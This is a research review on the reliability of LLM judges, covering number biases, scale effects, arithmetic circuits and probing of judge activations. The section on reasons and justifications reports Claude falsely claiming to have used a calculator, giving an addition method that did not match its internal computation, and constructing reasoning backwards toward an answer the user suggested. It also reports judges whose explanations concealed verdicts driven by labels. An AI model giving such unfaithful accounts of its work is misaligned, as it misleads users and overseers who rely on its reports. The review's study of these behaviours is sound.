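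The researchers tested the correction on four rating tasks, comparing expected ratings with human ones by Spearman correlation. On the scale used here, 100 means that two sets of ratings put items in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For judging how similar two sentences are, the mean correlation rose from 61.9 to 71.5 when the request for random numbers also included the task description. About four-fifths of that gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 7.45 to 47.0, while Qwen's rose only from 81.6 to 82.1. The mean rose from 34.4 to 38.0 for the coherence of summaries, and only from 13.0 to 13.8 for the helpfulness of model answers.

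The correction adds the same constants to Llama's logits for every pair of sentences, so it contains no information about any particular pair. If Llama's probabilities had been the same for all pairs, the corrected ratings would have been the same too, and their correlation with human ratings could not have risen. The probabilities must therefore have varied with similarity before the correction, although the number prior almost hid this variation. This does not show that Llama weighed the meaning of the sentences, because similar sentences often share words, and a rough count of shared words might produce much of the correlation.

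A constant correction can change the order of two texts because the expected rating depends on all the probabilities. Suppose text A has probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 for the scores 1, 2 and 3, and text B has 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. Their expected ratings are 2.95 and 2.94, so A ranks slightly higher. If the random-number frequencies are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, the corrected ratings are 2.00 and 2.14, and B ranks higher. The information that separates the texts is in the small probabilities of the low scores.

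The correction failed on model answers because it raised the probability of 3, which the models seldom produced as a random number. Every model except Prometheus already gave most answers a 3, whereas humans gave the top score, 4, more often than any other. A number prior therefore depends on the task, and a model may overuse one number when rating and another when choosing a number at random.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced favourite scores to alignment training, which follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They had four open models rate translations from 0 to 9 before and after this training. The scores varied widely before it and clustered around 8 afterwards, even for language pairs whose human ratings had quite different distributions.

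The change after alignment was most extreme for Gemma on English-to-German translations. Its kurtosis, which measures how sharply scores cluster around one value, rose from 0.27 to 128, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. A model that wrote plausible scores without assessing the translations would produce much the same pattern. But in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, the aligned version agreed better with human ratings than the original did; the four exceptions were all Gemma. So for most of these models, the training that concentrated their scores around one value also made the scores more sensitive to quality. The original models' more varied scores may have been partly random, because such models follow instructions poorly.

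### Changing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested whether scores carry over from one scale to another by changing only the numbers. GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and general assistance, first from 0 to 5 and then on twelve other scales. The researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 100:

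100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Compared with those on the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the ratings moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, were more affected than tasks with checkable answers.

A further test compared narrow scales with a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of ratings moved by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% on an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The raw scores explain this difference. Several other scales with odd limits caused no such jump, so awkward decimals alone do not explain it.

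| Scale | Most common score | Share of ratings | Position from 0 to 100 | Ratings that moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |

The judge often gave 7.0 on both of the first two scales, although 7.0 is the maximum on one and only four-fifths of the way up the other. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge also gave many scores of 2.0, but these are so close to the top that they count as 95 out of 100. The ratings therefore change when the judge uses a familiar number even though it is some way below the maximum.

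This is strong evidence of a number prior, but the judge may still have assessed the answers. It could have rated an answer as excellent and then given 7.0 because scales more often end at 7 than at 7.2. Kim and colleagues tried telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, 64.8% of ratings on the 6.2–7.2 scale had differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale, and with the new instruction only 3.2% did. The clearer instruction seems to have fixed a reporting problem, but the judge now gave the maximum to 95.4% of the answers, and a judge that gave it to every answer would also produce ratings that agreed across scales. On open-ended requests, the same instruction reduced the share of ratings that differed by more than 10 points only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

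The researchers also had seventeen judges rate the same answers on two scales, from 0 to 5 and from 0.74 to 1.48. Stronger judges generally gave steadier ratings. Ratings moved by more than 10 points in 5.3% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.7% for GPT-5.4, compared with 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Exceptions included the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which was steadier than the version four times its size.

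Gemma-3-4B's ratings moved by more than 10 points in 88.0% of cases, yet it scored the correct answer higher in about 87.5% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer (counting ties as half). A judge can therefore score very erratically and still distinguish good answers from bad ones. But this task may not require much evaluation, because the prompt included a reference answer where one existed, and a judge could do well by checking whether the two answers matched.

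When GPT-5-mini rated answers from eight models, the models' ranking also stayed the same on all six scales tested, even though moving from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average score on open-ended requests by 9.8 points. But each model's score was an average over 500 answers, and averaging hides a lot of instability in individual ratings.

More recent models show similar effects. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on sixteen scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved ratings by an average of about a tenth of the scale's length, and moved about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high).

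Some of this movement is only rounding. Suppose a perfectly consistent rater's assessments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding them to a three-point scale (0, 0.5 and 1) would move them by 0.125 on average and put one text in six into a different category. Some of the comparisons involved three-point scales, so the averages overstate how inconsistent the models were.

Jo and colleagues also tested whether ratings shift because the model's criteria are vague. If so, a detailed rubric should steady them. It should not help if the model instead converts its assessments into numbers unreliably. The rubric did not help, which fits the mixed case better than a vague evaluation. However, a rubric might also make no difference to a model that evaluated nothing.

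### Changing the labels and their order

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept a five-level scale but changed how the prompt presented it. They listed the level descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. They set the temperature to 0, so the judge always took its most probable token and random sampling could not explain the differences in scores.

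Reversing the order changed 46.2% of the ratings that Qwen3-8B gave on one benchmark and 23.6% of those from GPT-4o. Yet the ratings' correlation with human scores hardly changed, going from 0.509 to 0.522 for Qwen and from 0.567 to 0.584 for GPT-4o. This is possible because most of the changes were small, averaging little more than one level for Qwen. If an answer deserves about 3.5, a judge that gives it 3 under one prompt and 4 under another is inconsistent but no less accurate. On another benchmark, however, the same reversal lowered Qwen's agreement with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.664 to 0.550.

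When scoring with numbers, GPT-4o tended to give 4, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 5 to more than half of the answers. When letters replaced the numbers, the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. Letters should have removed a habit of producing the token "4" or "5", so a judge may favour a level, such as "good but not perfect", as well as a particular numeral. Asking a judge for random numbers would not necessarily detect a preference for a level.

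Adding a scored sample answer had a larger effect. When the sample's score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were rating. A sample with a score of 5 did not shift the ratings toward its own score, and it improved agreement with human scores.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

In other settings, judges avoid the extremes. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used about 100 drawings with each score. GPT-5 came within one point of the clinical score for 92% of them, about as often as the best image model trained for the task. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that clinicians had scored 5, and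 a 1 to 57 of the 97 they had scored 0.

Errors at the ends of a 0 to 5 scale always put the score too close to the middle, so any inaccurate rater will show some of this pattern. The trained image model made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, against 34.0% for GPT-5, so rating errors in general probably explain much of the effect but not all of it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognize an extreme drawing but tends not to give it an extreme score. They point out that it was able to use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But these figures also fit a different explanation, that GPT-5 didn't distinguish those drawings from the ones that deserved a 5. If it had distinguished them and was only reluctant to give 5s, it should still have given more 5s to the better group, but it gave that group slightly fewer.

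At the bottom of the scale, by contrast, GPT-5 did distinguish drawings that deserved a 0 from those that deserved a 1. It gave a 0 to about 35% of the first group and to only two drawings in the second, so its threshold for a 0 was too strict. The same judge therefore seems to show both kinds of failure on one task.

The researchers then added 30 scored drawings to the prompt as examples. GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, while its accuracy on those that deserved a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt, in case it had made the model cautious, lowered accuracy on drawings that deserved the top score to 5%. The examples may have taught the model what to look for, or only where to draw the line between a 4 and a 5.

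### Repeating and comparing

The simplest test of consistency is to ask a model to rate the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from twelve judges, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent one. Random sampling accounts for some of this variation.

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) found in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* that averaging five such ratings usually made smaller judges agree more closely with GPT-4. For Llama 2's ratings of harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Averaging cancels random variation, so the separate ratings must have varied around a value that depended on the text. The judges' ratings from 1 to 5 agreed fairly well with their ratings from 1 to 10, but much less well with their choices among phrases from "strongly disagree"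 to "strongly agree".

High consistency is weak evidence that a model evaluates what it scores, because a judge that always answers 4 is perfectly consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which Llama 3 8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5 7B but agreed less with human ratings. Llama repeated its ratings exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen 92.3%. On mathematics, Llama's ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.026), compared with 0.506 for Qwen's.

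Many researchers expect relative judgements to be steadier than absolute ones, because a judge comparing two answers doesn't need to decide what a 4 means. The unchanged ranking of eight models in Kim and colleagues' study supports this for averages, but individual comparisons can be unstable too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed their choice between the same two answers about 14% of the time. On many questions they never reversed it, but on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini did so 56% of the time.

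The two methods can also give different results for the same model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models' cultural preferences by having them evaluate cover letters. Ratings of single letters clustered near neutral, whereas comparative ratings were more spread out and included more strongly negative ones. Comparison may bring out preferences that don't show in cautious single ratings. It may also produce differences where the model had no preference, because the model is asked for one.

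Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that gave each answer one fixed score and picked the higher could not do this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that earlier researchers treated such cycles as unreliability to be corrected, and examines whether a model's choices mix several orderings. For example, a judge might give more weight to accuracy when comparing A with B, and to clarity when comparing B with C. Each comparison would then rest on relevant features, but no single measure of overall quality would determine all the choices.

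### Human raters

People show many of the same habits. Jo and colleagues describe a survey experiment from 1991 in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, although the words at each end were the same. The negative numbers apparently made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality in question, and not just its absence. Kim and colleagues' results contain a similar difference. GPT-5-mini's ratings of writing averaged 84.5 out of 100 on a scale from 0 to 10, but 91.4 on one from −5 to 5. (On some questions with checkable answers, the difference was small and went the other way.)

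Psychologists have also long studied people's tendency to avoid the ends of rating scales. People's preferences can form cycles too, as models' do. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested qualified human evaluators on difficult comparisons between good answers and found high rates of inconsistency and cycles.

Human raters also often disagree with one another. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviews of machine-learning papers, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among human reviewers at one conference was only 0.34, and the figures for the five models tested ranged from 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.36 for GPT-5. So a judge that agrees only modestly with one human rater may be doing about as well as another human would. But the models' ratings were higher and less varied than the human ones, which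 is consistent with a number prior.

People have all these faults and still evaluate what they rate, so a judge with the same faults may be evaluating too. But the shared faults don't prove that it is, because models learn from text that people wrote, including many ratings, and could pick up human rating habits along with the scores people usually give. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learned to avoid extreme scores from human preferences during alignment training. A model could learn this whether or not it also learned to assess what it rates.

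### Missing evaluations and badly reported ones

Suppose two judges both give a 4 to every competent summary. In the first, some internal quantity rises steadily with coherence, but the last step converts every value above a certain level into the same set of probabilities, so the scores don't show the differences it computed between competent summaries. The second checks only whether the summary is readable and on the right subject, then produces its usual number without evaluating coherence. Their scores and the probabilities behind them could be identical for every summary, on every scale and with every wording of the prompt.

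When a correction to the output fails, as it did on model answers, the reason is uncertain. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' limited ability. But the correction targeted the wrong number, and the models may have assessed the answers better than their scores suggest. Even a perfect correction could recover only what reached the probabilities, so it would miss an assessment that the model formed and then lost in earlier layers.

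## Adding and comparing numbers, in one pass and in written steps

Two judges can give identical scores even if only one of them has evaluated anything. Arithmetic is a cleaner test of whether a model computes its answer because we know that 36 + 59 is 95, whereas nobody can say exactly how a summary's coherence should translate into a number from 1 to 5. Researchers can also compare what happens inside the model with the possible ways of adding the two numbers.

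A model could memorize sums, estimate them or calculate them. Memorization doesn't help with sums that were missing from the training data. If the model estimates, small errors should be more common than large ones. A calculation gets new sums right, and it may have intermediate results that a researcher can find in the activations and change.

The number of possible problems is sometimes enough to rule out memorization. A model could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But Levy and Geva (2025) report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> such problems, far more than its training data could contain.

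### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" in a single pass. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They then graphed the replacement model's computation as features and their effects on one another.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the last digit. In the first, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer, which neither gives alone.

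The feature for 6 and 9 is in effect a memorized entry from the single-digit addition table, which many people also know by heart. The model therefore calculates this sum by combining memory and estimation.

The same feature also became active in texts that do not look like sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This edit is important evidence because the graph describes an imitation of the model and could be wrong about the original.

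*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar reuse in Llama, which applies ordinary base-10 addition to cyclic concepts. (The months of the year are a cycle, since January follows December.)

### Heuristics and circles

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four open models do arithmetic in a messier way. They used patching to locate the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, then the individual neurons, the units inside a multilayer perceptron. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most problems.

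Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others are active because the first number is even. Some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, while others pass information to later layers. Many small increases to the logit of 158 make it the most probable answer, although no single neuron identifies it. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

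They tested this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other heuristics also contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons of several types that all fitted a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

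The model's mistakes also fit this account. Slightly more heuristics matched the problems it got wrong than the problems it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's logit less.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and at a newer Llama. They propose a single method. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles, which the number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. For a circle with period *T*, the position is

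(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

The size and the circles together form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock face. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216°, six-tenths of the way round, and 324°. These total 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which total 342°, the position of 95.

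To check that GPT-J uses these positions, the researchers gave it a sum and replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix formula for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer that the substituted number would give by 7.21. Copying in the real activations for that number raised it by 8.34, and using a standard nine-dimensional summary of them raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

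Patching also showed where the addition happens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last position. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The natural way to build it is the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

but the researchers could not isolate this step in the model. They have good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum and uses it, but not that it gets the sum by trigonometry.

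The two papers may be describing some of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to many important neurons rises and falls like a cosine as *a* + *b* increases. If the period is 10, such a neuron is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so it could also count as a heuristic. The remaining disagreement is whether a model first represents the whole sum and then reads the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's.

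Different models may also have learned different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When the numbers were spread over several tokens, the models had to compute each output token as a remainder after division by 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When a sum fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied haphazardly with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights.

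### Whether many heuristics make a computation

For two-digit sums, these models meet most of the standard for computing a score. The answer depends on the right features, the two numbers being added. The models reach it through internal quantities such as "near 92" or the helix for the sum, and editing internal quantities changes the answer in the expected way. Nikankin and colleagues found no algorithm, but this is consistent with computing the sum, because by an algorithm they mean one procedure that works for all numbers, and a computation can be more limited.

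The borderline case was a model whose heuristics combine only in the logits of the possible answers. Some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe may work this way. But when Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a likely answer, and later steps also use the 9 as an intermediate result if other features indicate that the calculation continues. Those steps could not multiply the sum by 3 if it existed only as a preference among output tokens.

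The standard also requires the process to extend to new cases. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise a difficulty with this from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both operations, so they cannot show whether you should say that 68 + 57 is 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues argue that good results on any finite test leave the same doubt about a model.

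In their experiments, models added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they tried from earlier research delayed the collapse to longer numbers, but none prevented it. The paper argues that a model that had learned the actual rule for addition would instead get worse gradually, through slips and limited memory.

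That expectation seems too strong. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails suddenly at the ninth digit, but nobody concludes that it wasn't adding before. The collapse is good evidence that a model lacks a general rule for numbers of any length, but it doesn't show how the model gets shorter sums right. Experiments on activations are better evidence of that than the model's answers. A model that followed quus would need something inside it that responds to whether a number has reached 57. Similarly, an LLM judge might compute scores for texts of ordinary length but give meaningless scores for texts much longer than any it has trained on.

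### Digits and sizes

Levy and Geva found that when models added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Llama 3 8B added seven numbers in 5,000 problems, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If models added the numbers as whole quantities and made small errors, wrong answers should cluster around the right one instead.

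Llama's comparisons had a similar pattern. The researchers asked it which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. A model that compared sizes should find 121 and 921 much easier to compare than 121 and 122. Llama was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed, so a larger difference did not make the comparison easier.

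Probes for the individual digits recovered the whole number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole number's position on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then edited one digit in Llama's activations to add 5 to it, wrapping around after 9. Given "375 + 0 =", for example, the edited model should answer 325. It gave the exact intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, but it came close in about half of cases, usually within one of the intended digit. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, but the model may also represent numbers in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, for example, includes the number's size as well as its position on the circles.

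Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers digit by digit protects against noise. If a model represented 120 only as a single quantity, a 1% error could turn it into 121. The same error in each digit would be too small to change any of them.

Later research has found more of this digit-by-digit structure. According to the literature review in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, one team found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in a model that reads "347" as a single token. Another team found that mistakes in long additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits.

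These errors might also affect ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge could evaluate an essay well but print 64 instead of 84 because it got one digit wrong when converting its assessment to a number. Someone who saw only the score would think the evaluation was bad. This error is less of a worry on a scale from 1 to 5, where the score has only one digit. If a program has a model pick the better of two essays by comparing their written totals, the model must also get the comparison right, and Llama 3 8B got between 3% and 8% of these simple comparisons wrong.

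### Scoring with a rubric

A judge does not have to do everything in one pass. It can rate an essay on each criterion of a rubric, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results, writing down every step. Suppose the weights for coherence, accuracy and style are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge gives ratings of 4, 3 and 5:

(4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.2) = 2.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.9

Anyone can check this sum, and the model can use its earlier results, which is the advantage of intermediate tokens. But each rating comes from activations that the reader cannot see. If the essay deserved only a 2 for coherence, the total should have been 2.9, even though the written arithmetic is correct.

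In many systems, a formula rather than the judge calculates the total. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), the judge returns a whole-number score and a short reason for each criterion, and the formula multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. For example, two desirable properties with weights of 10 and 5 and scores of 4 and 2 contribute 50, and a fault with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30. The formula converts the result, 20 out of a possible 60, to 33.3 out of 100. Each task had between 16 and 77 criteria.

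When a program adds up the ratings, the program computes the total, so the only question about the model is whether it computed the ratings. The ratings also seem to matter more for accuracy than how the program combines them. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judgements on each criterion fixed while changing how a program weighted and combined them, and none of the changes brought a consistent improvement.

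The judgements are much less certain than the sums. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged research reports against the same criteria and agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The total doesn't show this uncertainty. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most rubric systems give every criterion equal weight, so a doubtful verdict on tone counts as much as a nearly certain one on length.

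A rubric is also of little use if the judge forms one overall impression and repeats it for every criterion. Haldar and colleagues looked for this in ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both of their judges distinguished the four criteria about as sharply as experts did, and much more sharply than crowd workers. But the scores did not reliably show how the judge separated the criteria internally. In Gemma 3, the features associated with coherence overlapped most with those for relevance, while its coherence scores agreed most closely with its fluency scores.

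### Reasons and justifications

Judges often give reasons for their ratings, but those reasons may not describe how the ratings came about. After Claude answered an addition problem with 95, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this answer showed the same two paths as before, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. One would expect this difference if a model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text and learns to add in some other way.

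That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce it. The same is true of any explanation a judge gives after its score. Reasons that come before an answer can influence it, but not always in the way they appear to. When Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it actually using the square root of 64. A harder problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user suggested a final answer of 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, its reasoning led to the new one. If a prompt reveals which score the user hopes for, a judge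 could construct its reasons in the same way.

Several experiments show that text written before a score can affect it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had models rate how plausible an answer was, with and without arguments for or against it. Arguments in favour raised many of the ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before choosing between two answers. This made most judges less consistent on easy pairs. On difficult pairs, some weaker models became much less consistent, but DeepSeek-V3 did as well or slightly better, so its explanations may have contributed little to those choices.

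*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges on pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, so the correct verdict was a tie. The models almost never declared a tie when they gave a verdict and then explained it. They declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases when they first had to write notes with quotations on each criterion and then score the summaries from those notes alone. But they also declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases with a prompt that named the criteria and whose output format still put the verdict before the explanation. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the written notes.

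The notes made a clearer difference when the researchers added labels to identify which summary came from a language model. They first swapped the labels and then corrected them, leaving the summaries unchanged. After the correction, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts with the verdict-first prompt, but between 5% and 22% with the notes. The paper doesn't report margins of error, but this gap is large. A reader who saw only the explanations would not know that so many of the verdicts depended on the labels.

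*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines when a model acting as a judge settles on its verdict. The judges had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning first, and the verdict word it then chose had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses. The verdict only repeated a decision the model had already reached in its reasoning. An expected rating calculated at that point would hardly differ from the printed score, and researchers who want to know how the decision arose have to look at earlier tokens.

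In a second experiment, the judges first listed the evidence on each side, which led three of the four to give fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence. But GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of the 27 cases where it still took a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. A judge may reasonably decide that the opposing evidence is weak, and no independent reviewers had confirmed that these claims were disputed. Even so, a reader could not have predicted the verdict from the listed reasons alone.

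Research on mathematical reasoning has found similar results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. In another experiment, replacing a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose lab ran that experiment, compares such text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory.

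Models can nevertheless use written steps to carry out long, correct arguments. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, the model did this in its own written reasoning, without a proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses a proof checker called Lean. Either way, others can check a finished proof step by step, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether the text reflects how the model found it. Nobody can check a rubric this way. A program could confirm that the weighted ratings add up to 3.9, but the step from the essay to "Coherence: 4" isn't written down, and studying it means looking at the model's activations.

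## Reading a quality judgment from a model's activations

Researchers can look for a judge model's assessment of an essay by training a probe to predict human ratings from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new essays, the ratings are decodable, but it is harder to tell whether the model had already evaluated the essays or the probe learned to evaluate them from other information in the activations.

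### How a probe study works

Researchers studying a judge keep the model's weights fixed, so the probe can use only what the model already computes. They usually record the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the rating token.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) ran 25 base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, on 75 answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. For each layer and task, they fitted a probe on all but one of the answers, used it to predict the human score of the remaining one, and repeated this for every answer. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average score and negative for anything worse. At each model's best layer, R² averaged 0.77 for essays, 0.63 for emails and 0.43 for short answers. R² at the last layer was usually only about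 two-thirds of that at the best layer, so some of the information faded before the output.

These figures need a control because the activations at one position consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there were only 30 essays. A probe could fit its training scores perfectly even if they were random. Picking the best of up to 42 layers also makes a good result by chance more likely. The researchers shuffled the scores among the answers 1,000 times and repeated the procedure. After a correction for the number of layers, the probes predicted the real scores better than the shuffled ones in all 25 models for essays, in 22 for emails and in only 9 for short answers.

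Shuffling the scores shows that something in the activations correlates with them, but it doesn't identify what. If good essays tend to be longer, a probe that detects only length will predict the real scores well and shuffled ones badly. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a second probe that uses only short sequences of characters from the text. If this probe predicts the scores as well as the first, the activations have added nothing to the prediction. Researchers can also remove the influence of length and similar features before they fit the probe.

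### Judges that choose the wrong answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram used this last control in *Opening LLM Judges*. Part of their study used the adversarial section of LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the better-looking answer is worse. Fifty judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance. On an easier section, the typical judge was right 89% of the time.

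Probes on the same judges' activations matched the human labels in 84.6% of the adversarial pairs, but always picking the shorter answer would have matched the labels in 79.9%. The judges did worse than chance partly because they favoured longer answers, and a probe trained on the human labels could simply have learned to favour shorter ones.

The researchers therefore used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and fitted new probes to what remained. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, while the control with shuffled labels scored 50.7%. In a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probes were right 68.4% of the time and the verdicts 48.2%.

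The 68.6% figure is a better measure of what the activations hold beyond length than the 84.6% figure, but it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because regression can leave traces of a feature behind, and there may be surface features that nobody measured. It could be too low if some answers are better because they are brief, since removing length would also remove part of their quality.

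The researchers repeated the comparison on seven more benchmarks, with the same 50 judges. The table shows how often each method matched the human labels.

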